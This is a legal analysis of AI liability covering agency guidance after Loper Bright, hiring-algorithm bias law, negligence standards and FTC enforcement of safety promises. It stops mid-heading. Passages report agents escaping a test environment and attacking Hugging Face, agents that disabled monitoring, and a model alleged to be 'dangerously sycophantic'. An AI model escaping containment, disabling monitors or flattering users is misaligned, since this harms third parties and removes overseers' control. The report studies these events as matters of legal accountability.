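Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges must now find the best reading themselves. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, and earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* remain valid.

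The U.S. Supreme Court's decision to end *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright* (2024) matters more for legislative rules than for guidance. The Court had already held in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000) that opinion letters and similar documents deserve respect only to the extent that their reasoning is persuasive. That standard comes from *Skidmore*, which the Court quoted with approval in *Loper Bright*.

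Judges still disagree about how much respect to give an agency's interpretation, as Justice Elena Kagan predicted in a dissent quoted in Ballotpedia's *Skidmore deference*. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* describes a Ninth Circuit panel that gave "Skidmore deference" to an immigration board's view of when theft can lead to deportation. Critics objected that the panel had adopted the board's reading without analysing the statute. The Fourth Circuit later took the same approach.

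*Against Deferential Skidmore* (McGinnis and Pillari 2026) argues that judges may learn from an agency's explanation but may not give it extra weight because an expert agency wrote it. This is a reasonable reading of *Loper Bright*, but it is hard to enforce because a judge inclined to trust the agency can write that its explanation was convincing.

### How hiring guidelines gained weight in court

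In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted good work. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination but allows "professionally developed" ability tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had issued guidelines interpreting that phrase to mean job-related tests.

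The Supreme Court gave the EEOC's guidelines "great deference" and ruled against the company. It held that a neutral requirement that disproportionately affects one race is illegal unless the employer can justify it by the needs of the job, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. The Court also found support for the EEOC's view in the legislative history, so it might have reached the same result without the guidelines.

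The guidelines mattered more in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Shortly before trial, a paper mill hired a psychologist to show that its tests predicted job performance. The Court compared his study with the EEOC's guidelines and found it defective. For example, he relied on vague rankings by supervisors and tested mostly experienced white workers, though many applicants were young, inexperienced and not white. Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that the majority was applying the guidelines too rigidly.

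The EEOC has never had the power to make these guidelines binding. It acknowledges that Title VII lets it issue legislative rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court gave little weight to an EEOC guideline on pregnancy, partly because it contradicted the agency's earlier position.

#### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, an employer calculates the share of each group's applicants that it selects, then divides each share by the highest one. If the result, now often called an impact ratio, is below four-fifths (0.8), the agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

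Suppose a hiring algorithm selects 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 90 of 400 women (22.5%) for interviews. The impact ratio is 22.5 ÷ 30, or 0.75. The employer might then have to show that the algorithm measures something the job requires. If the algorithm had selected six more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8.

The ratio alone can mislead because it ignores the number of applicants. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, and often regard a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as unlikely to be due to chance.

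| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 90 of 400 | 0.75 | Yes | 2.8 |
| 12 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.83 | No | 7.9 |

In the second row, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, so the employer may just have been unlucky. In the third, the algorithm meets the four-fifths rule, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both situations.

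Courts have never treated 0.8 as a legal limit. In 1988 four Supreme Court justices called it no more than a rule of thumb. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies would usually take no action if an employer's final hiring numbers were balanced, but the Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that balanced final numbers do not excuse a discriminatory test along the way. An employer therefore can't defend a biased screening algorithm just by hiring more women at the interview stage.

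### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to disclose impact ratios for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must calculate the ratios by sex and race every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

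In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that, of 391 employers, only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only in certain cases, such as when the employer relies on its score alone or gives the score more weight than any other factor. So two companies can use the same software but only one may need an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the rules apply. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

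Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The software may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

The federal rule of thumb may help explain this. A company that posts a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a Title VII lawsuit. If it posts nothing, it risks a city fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, and only if the city acts. The company's lawyers could reasonably decide that posting nothing would cost less than posting the ratio.

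Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had not brought any enforcement actions by September 2024, though some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The comptroller's auditors checked 32 companies the city had already reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

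### Guidance as a warning: *FTC v. Wyndham*

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole data on more than 619,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair business practices, sued the company for poor security. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015).

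The court asked whether Wyndham could have foreseen that a judge might find its security unfair. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep factory-default passwords. The judges had "little trouble" finding that the company had enough notice, especially after the second break-in.

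The court turned only then to a 2007 FTC guidebook. The guidebook advised companies to use firewalls and strong passwords and to consider encryption, but it did not say that any particular measure was compulsory. The court wrote that this advice "could certainly have helped" Wyndham to see the risk. It also cited the FTC's earlier complaints against other companies. But the court described these materials as reinforcing its conclusion, so Wyndham would almost certainly have lost without them.

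Wyndham lost partly because it argued, seven times by the court's count, that no FTC document deserved deference. A company is entitled to much clearer notice when a court defers to an agency's interpretation than when the court interprets the statute itself. The judges accepted Wyndham's argument and therefore applied the lower standard of notice. Since *Loper Bright*, judges interpret more statutes without deference, so other companies may also find it harder to demand the higher standard.

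### Government briefs in two algorithm cases

An agency can also give a court its views by filing a brief in a lawsuit between other parties. These briefs do not bind the judge either, and judges may be wary of a legal theory that an agency first presents during a case.

#### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer.

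The EEOC supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that the agency argued, among other things, that Workday was an "employment agency", which Title VII also covers.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she let his disparate-impact claims continue because Workday might be the employers' agent. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination count "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and other courts had held outside companies liable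 when employers delegated their traditional functions to them.

Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, recommend some candidates and reject others. A company that sells a spreadsheet, by contrast, is not an agent just because an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants. Lin also worried that a vendor could secretly screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, and they didn't know about the screening, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

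Her order never cites the EEOC's brief. She may have found it useful, but her reasoning relies on the statutes and earlier cases, and she disagreed with the agency on one important point. She also assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, so her order did not establish that the software discriminates.

#### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a government voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. A landlord's management company rejected her because of a low score from SafeRent, which sells tenant-screening software. The score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher. She and others sued under the Fair Housing Act, and SafeRent argued that the act did not cover it because landlords make the decisions.

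In January 2023 the Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, which argued that the Fair Housing Act can cover tenant-screening companies and explained what plaintiffs must allege. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Angel Kelley (2023) agreed that the act could apply to SafeRent and let the housing-discrimination claims proceed. She mentioned the statement when she described the case and the parties' arguments, but did not rely on it for her conclusions. She relied on the act's broad wording, earlier decisions and a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulation, which is binding, unlike the statement.

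Both sides also argued about HUD's nonbinding guidance on credit scores. Kelley wrote in a footnote that the guidance might be relevant later but that she did not need to consider it yet. She thought a HUD handbook could support SafeRent's defence to a separate claim under Massachusetts consumer law, because HUD sometimes lets landlords reject applicants for poor credit. But she dismissed that claim on a different ground, that the plaintiffs had not alleged sufficiently egregious conduct.

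The court never decided whether the score was discriminatory. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.2 million, according to Law360's *Louis et al v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC et al*, and to restrict its scoring of voucher holders for five years.

### What happens when an agency withdraws its guidance

Agencies can remove or withdraw guidance before a lawsuit ends. Mobley sued in February 2023. That May, the EEOC published advice on applying the four-fifths rule to hiring software and warned employers that they could be responsible for a vendor's tool. The agency removed the advice from its website in January 2025, after President Trump took office. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one that applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to algorithmic scores of workers.

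The federal government also reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact law. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to make this enforcement a low priority, and the EEOC then instructed its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, with a final rule projected for November. It also proposed in the Federal Register to stop collecting employers' reports on their workers' race and sex, which help investigators find disparities.

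The Justice Department has repeatedly changed its policy on using guidance in court. In 2018 it barred its lawyers from treating a failure to follow guidance as proof of a violation in civil enforcement cases. They could still use guidance to show that a defendant knew what the law required. The Biden administration lifted the restriction in 2021, and Attorney General Pam Bondi revoked the Biden policy in February 2025. These policies restrict only the department's own lawyers.

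Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an employer can still be liable for a biased algorithm even if federal agencies withdraw every guideline on the subject. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* makes a similar point about another set of EEOC guidelines, whose withdrawal changed neither Title VII nor earlier court decisions. Employers did lose some protection, because Title VII gives a defence to an employer that relied in good faith on certain written EEOC interpretations, and an interpretation can't support that defence for anything the employer does after the EEOC withdraws it.

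Private lawsuits continue too. In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over who might join his age-discrimination claim. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Their theory closely resembled the one in guidance the consumer bureau had withdrawn eight months earlier.

These plaintiffs have a harder job without a federal investigation. To calculate an impact ratio, a rejected applicant needs to know how the software scored everyone else, but normally can't see those scores. In the SafeRent case, Kelley refused to penalize the plaintiffs for this "informational disadvantage" at the start of the lawsuit. To win at trial, plaintiffs still have to get the data from the company and pay an expert to analyse it.

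## Can voluntary frameworks set the standard of care in a lawsuit?

A voluntary framework can help show how much care a developer should have taken, but judges and juries decide the standard of care in each case. A company can lose after following a framework or win after ignoring one. A legislature can give a framework more weight, as Ohio did for cybersecurity in 2018 and Texas did for AI in 2025. Colorado passed a similar law for AI in 2024, but the law that replaced it leaves the framework out.

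### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a developer is testing how well its AI agents can hack, and one of them escapes onto the internet and wipes a hospital's appointment system. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it can't rely on a procurement clause. It can still sue for negligence if it can prove four things:

1. **Duty.** The developer owed the hospital reasonable care. Courts usually recognise a duty to people whose bodies or property a company puts at risk, but they are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial.
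2. **Breach.** The developer took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. **Causation.** The hospital would have avoided the loss if the developer had been careful, and the loss was of a foreseeable kind.
4. **Harm.** The hospital actually lost something.

A 2025 California law bars companies that build or use AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability and causation.

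NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would matter mainly in deciding whether the developer breached its duty of care. The hospital's expert could testify that NIST recommends a precaution and that other developers take it, which would make it harder for the developer to argue that the precaution was unknown or impractical.

### Custom is evidence, not the answer

The classic case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Working radios would have picked up the storm warnings in time. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the tug company liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, so a company can't excuse its carelessness by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

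The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the modern rule in section 13 of its third Restatement of Torts. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. Courts often treat published safety standards similarly. The Restatement is itself soft law, since no part of it is binding until a court adopts it, but courts have adopted much of it.

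Medicine is the main exception to the rule that custom is only evidence of reasonable care. In most malpractice cases the custom of the profession sets the standard, so a doctor who did what other competent doctors do will usually win. AI engineers have no licensing body and little settled practice, so courts will probably apply the general rule to them.

### Putting numbers on a skipped safeguard

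In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

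Suppose a voluntary framework recommends round-the-clock monitoring of agents in hacking tests. Monitoring would cost $3 million a year, and the developer skips it. Without monitoring, there is a 2% chance each year that an agent escapes and causes $400 million of damage. Monitoring would cut that chance to 0.5%, which would prevent an average of $6 million of damage a year (1.5% of $400 million). Skipping it was negligent because the damage it would prevent, on average, is greater than its cost.

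The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Loss from an escape | Yearly chance without monitoring | Yearly chance with monitoring | Average saving | Negligent to skip at $3 million? | Share of escapes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 2% | 0.5% | $6 million | Yes | 75% |
| $400 million | 2% | 1.5% | $2 million | No | 25% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.5% | $1.5 million | No | 75% |
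| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.08% | $4 million | Yes | 20% |

The $20 billion case is the most troubling because the developer was careless, but monitoring would have stopped only one escape in five. A plaintiff normally has to show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented its loss, so the hospital could prove breach and still lose on causation. To prove causation, it would need evidence about its own incident, such as logs of an alarm that nobody was watching.

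That case also depends on a guess. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of an accident to 0.09% instead of 0.08%, the average saving would be $2 million and the developer would not have been negligent. Nobody can estimate the risk of a rare AI accident that precisely. NIST doesn't try to, and its framework expressly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A recommendation from NIST is better evidence about B, because it suggests that informed people thought the precaution worth its cost. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, because judges usually just ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done.

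### The statutory shortcut

A plaintiff can avoid much of the argument over the standard of care if the defendant broke a safety statute. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, the violation can establish breach if the legislature meant the statute to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. Some states treat the violation as conclusive unless the defendant has a good excuse, and others treat it only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption.

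A developer doesn't violate a statute by ignoring the NIST framework, so a plaintiff can't use a statutory violation to establish negligence. But a legislature can write the framework into a statute and specify the legal effect of following it. So far, legislatures have mostly done this to protect defendants.

| Law | Role of the framework | Who can use it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
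| Ohio, 2018 | A defence to tort claims over data breaches | A business, including against private plaintiffs | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 | Part of a defence, and a factor in judging some companies' risk programmes | A company sued by the attorney general | Replaced from January 2027 |
| Texas, 2025 | Part of a defence | A company sued by the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2026 | None | Nobody | Due to start in January 2027 |

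#### Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system intended to encourage suicide or illegally discriminate. Only the attorney general can sue, and penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company can't cure.

A company "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. This defence is narrow, since a company that discovers the violation through red teaming or a customer's complaint gets the same protection without following any framework.

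The act also contains a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". The presumption helps every defendant and is unrelated to NIST. It is hard to see what it accomplishes, because the chapter never imposes a general duty of reasonable care and most of its bans depend on intent. It is probably left over from an earlier, broader bill.

A parent who sues a chatbot company in Texas for negligence can't base the claim on this act, and the company can't use the act's defence against the parent. Either side could still offer NIST's text as ordinary evidence. The act also refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

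#### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required more of companies. To use its defence, a company had to find and cure the violation and comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It could substitute an equivalent framework or one the attorney general had designated. The company had the burden of proof.

The 2024 act also made NIST's framework a factor in judging how companies managed risk. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the framework or a similar standard. The act presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it complied with the act and the attorney general's rules, so the framework affected the presumption only indirectly. Both the presumption and the defence applied only when the attorney general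 sued.

Colorado legislators delayed the 2024 AI act's effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May, during xAI's lawsuit. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), so the 2024 duties apparently took effect for the six months in between. But the pause in enforcement covered both versions, according to DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and nobody appears to have used the NIST defence.

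The replacement does not mention NIST and has no presumption of care or comparable defence. Companies must instead notify people about automated decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Until 2030, a company will generally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues. Complying with the new act is expressly no defence to other claims, including product liability.

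#### Has Ohio's safe harbor changed anything?

Ohio's Data Protection Act gives a business more protection than either state's AI act because it applies to lawsuits by private plaintiffs. When customers sue in tort after hackers steal their data, the business has a defence if it maintained and followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The programme must suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data, and the business has to prove that it qualifies. Ohio's legislators also said they were not setting a minimum standard, so a company without a programme isn't negligent for that reason alone.

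There is little evidence that Ohio's law changed how companies protect data. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Ohio businesses with similar ones elsewhere, and few if any reported cases have been decided on the defence. Many data-breach suits settle, or fail because the plaintiffs can't show an injury, before a court considers what security was reasonable. The defence also doesn't cover contract claims, which customers often add. Similar laws in Utah, Iowa and other states show only that legislators support the idea. Insurers and large customers were demanding the same security frameworks in those years, so even a clear improvement in Ohio would be hard to attribute to the law.

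### The chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed her negligence and product-liability claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided what care Character.AI owed.

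The best-known case against OpenAI began on 26 August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, according to Beecher Local's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* (2025). They later accused OpenAI of loosening its own published rules on how its models should respond when users talk about suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam violated its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in November, with allegations that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

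Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The plaintiffs in these cases rely mainly on evidence of what the company knew and what it had told its own staff and models to do, which is usually more useful to them than a NIST document. A jury can understand that a company overruled its own safety team, but it needs an expert to explain how a general recommendation to manage risk applies to one teenager's conversations. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a case about a suicide linked to a chatbot.

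### Two suits over frontier development

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a real version of the escaped-agent example. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

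The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers serious interference with rights that the whole public shares. Neither is a negligence claim, although this argument resembles one. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The state also alleges, as a separate theory, that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive.

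The nuisance claim has some precedent. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. That hazard affected thousands of houses, while the July attack mainly hurt one company, so California will have to convince the court that how OpenAI tests models continues to endanger the public.

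Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*).

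Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on executives' warnings. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and similar remarks by Sam Altman. A court can generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, and these warnings make it very hard for the companies to argue that nobody foresaw a disaster.

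But a company can foresee a danger without breaking a law. A warning can support the probability and severity of harm (P and L in Hand's formula) without identifying a precaution that the company should have taken. The nonprofits say the only adequate precaution is to stop, and a judge may well decide that a legislature should make that choice. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property themselves. This is possible, because California's Supreme Court has accepted staff time that an organisation diverted to fight a business practice, but the defendants will contest it.

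No court appears to have ruled on either suit by early December. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that California was singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since July.

### Vague standards and paper compliance

One objection to using the NIST framework in court is that a plaintiff could almost never show that a company violated it. For example, it calls for a company to evaluate its AI system "regularly for safety risks", without specifying how often or with which tests. The defendant's expert can describe nearly any testing programme as consistent with this recommendation.

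Courts in negligence cases can work with some vagueness in a voluntary framework, since "reasonable care" is no more precise. Expert witnesses make that standard concrete by describing what competent companies do. A developer's own plan can make it even more concrete. If the developer promised its board that it would test every release and then skipped one, the jury has a specific departure to consider.

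Vague wording is more harmful in a safe harbor because it makes compliance easy to claim. Defense contractors exaggerated their cybersecurity scores even when they had 110 listed requirements to check, and the Texas act sets no score for "substantially complies." A company could buy a well-written policy, change little else and expect protection.

Defenders of safe harbors can reply that the company still has to convince a court, and that records written for this purpose may reveal what it failed to do. This is a reasonable answer for Ohio, which also requires a business to follow its programme, not just write one. Colorado's 2024 version was better because the company also had to fix the problem. Texas separately gives companies a chance to fix violations, but its internal-review defence doesn't require them to do so.

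### Will companies stop publishing standards?

Companies might publish less if plaintiffs can use their documents against them. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had disabled monitoring, and a month later it published research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Boone reports that California cites both in its lawsuit.

Courts offer companies some protection. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a wet floor, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manual showed what Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary care. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Courts also generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But many courts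 don't extend this rule to reports about what went wrong, so it may not protect the kind of research OpenAI published.

A company that publishes no standard also takes a risk, because a plaintiff can compare it with competitors that have one. California also requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Companies are therefore more likely to keep publishing and let their lawyers make the promises vaguer than to stop. They may also see a risk in agreeing on a common standard. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses four developers of coordinating to slow AI development.

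### Harms too large or too spread out

Negligence law relies on the defendant being able to pay. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion creates a 0.1% chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will spend far too little on prevention. Insurance may not fill the gap. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

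Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe leaves them unable to. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court is willing to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so punitive damages for an accident that did $10 million of damage would usually be limited to less than $100 million.

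A harm spread across many people causes the opposite problem. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to ten million people, few of them will know it, and fewer will have a loss worth suing over. An attorney general can sue on behalf of all of them, and a court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt. Both November suits ask for such orders. But the judge would then have to decide what safe AI development looks like and supervise companies that change their models every few months.

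## What happens when a company breaks a safety promise it made voluntarily?

Regulators can sue a company over a broken safety promise if the promise misled consumers. The judge can compare what the company said with what it did, which is easier than deciding what safe AI development looks like. California made this kind of claim against OpenAI in November 2026. But under federal law a first offence rarely leads to a fine, and a company can often avoid liability by openly withdrawing its promise.

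### How a promise becomes a duty

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC explained that it must show three things to prove deception:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, which here means likely to affect what consumers chose or did, not whether the government would have paid.

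The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that explicit claims are material. A slogan such as "we care deeply about safety" is probably too vague to be deceptive.

If a developer's website says an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and the developer then releases two models without those tests, the FTC can demand documents from the company. Scully and Keegan (2017), in *IAPP Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement*, write that companies rarely challenge these demands, probably because a challenge makes a private investigation public. Most cases end in a consent order, usually lasting 20 years, in which the company admits nothing but agrees not to misrepresent its testing again.

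The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers. The company does face fines if it later breaks an FTC order. These can exceed $50,000 per violation, and a single false statement made to many customers may count as many violations.

The FTC has one other way to get fines. It can send companies a notice describing conduct it has already condemned in an order against someone else, then seek penalties from any recipient that does the same thing. But the earlier order can't be a consent order, as the FTC explains, so the agency would have to litigate a case about a broken safety promise to the end before it could use this power against other AI developers.

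#### The privacy precedent

No general federal statute makes American companies publish a privacy policy, but since the late 1990s the FTC has treated published policies as enforceable promises. Google accepted a consent order in 2011 over its use of Gmail users' data. A year later it paid $22.5 million for breaking the order by tracking users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them that the browser's default settings would prevent this. The FTC supported the fine partly by citing Google's statement that it followed an advertising trade group's voluntary code.

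In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for breaking the FTC order it had accepted in 2012. The penalty was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, which is serious even for a very large company, but it came seven years after the order, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

### The FTC's cases about AI

In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies as part of Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, three involved deceptive business opportunities, a familiar kind of fraud now marketed with claims about AI. In another case, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

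A December 2024 case involved a claim closer to an AI principle. The FTC accused IntelliVision of saying, without adequate evidence, that its facial-recognition software had no racial or gender bias. No federal statute required the software to be unbiased, so the FTC based its case on the company's claim that it was.

The fifth case in Operation AI Comply concerned Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, and that offering the tool was unfair. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC approved the settlement order in December 2024 and cancelled it a year later, with Rytr's consent.

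The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review made with Rytr's tool, or that the company knew of one. It quotes an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, who warned that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

This reversal does little to protect a developer that breaks a promise, because the FTC had never accused Rytr of breaking one. The commissioners cited the DoNotPay case with approval, and the FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. But the reversal does show how easily the FTC can set aside a settlement, so a developer that signs a 20-year order under one administration may not have to obey it under the next. In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders for burdens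 on AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr reversal as the first result.

### California's claim against OpenAI

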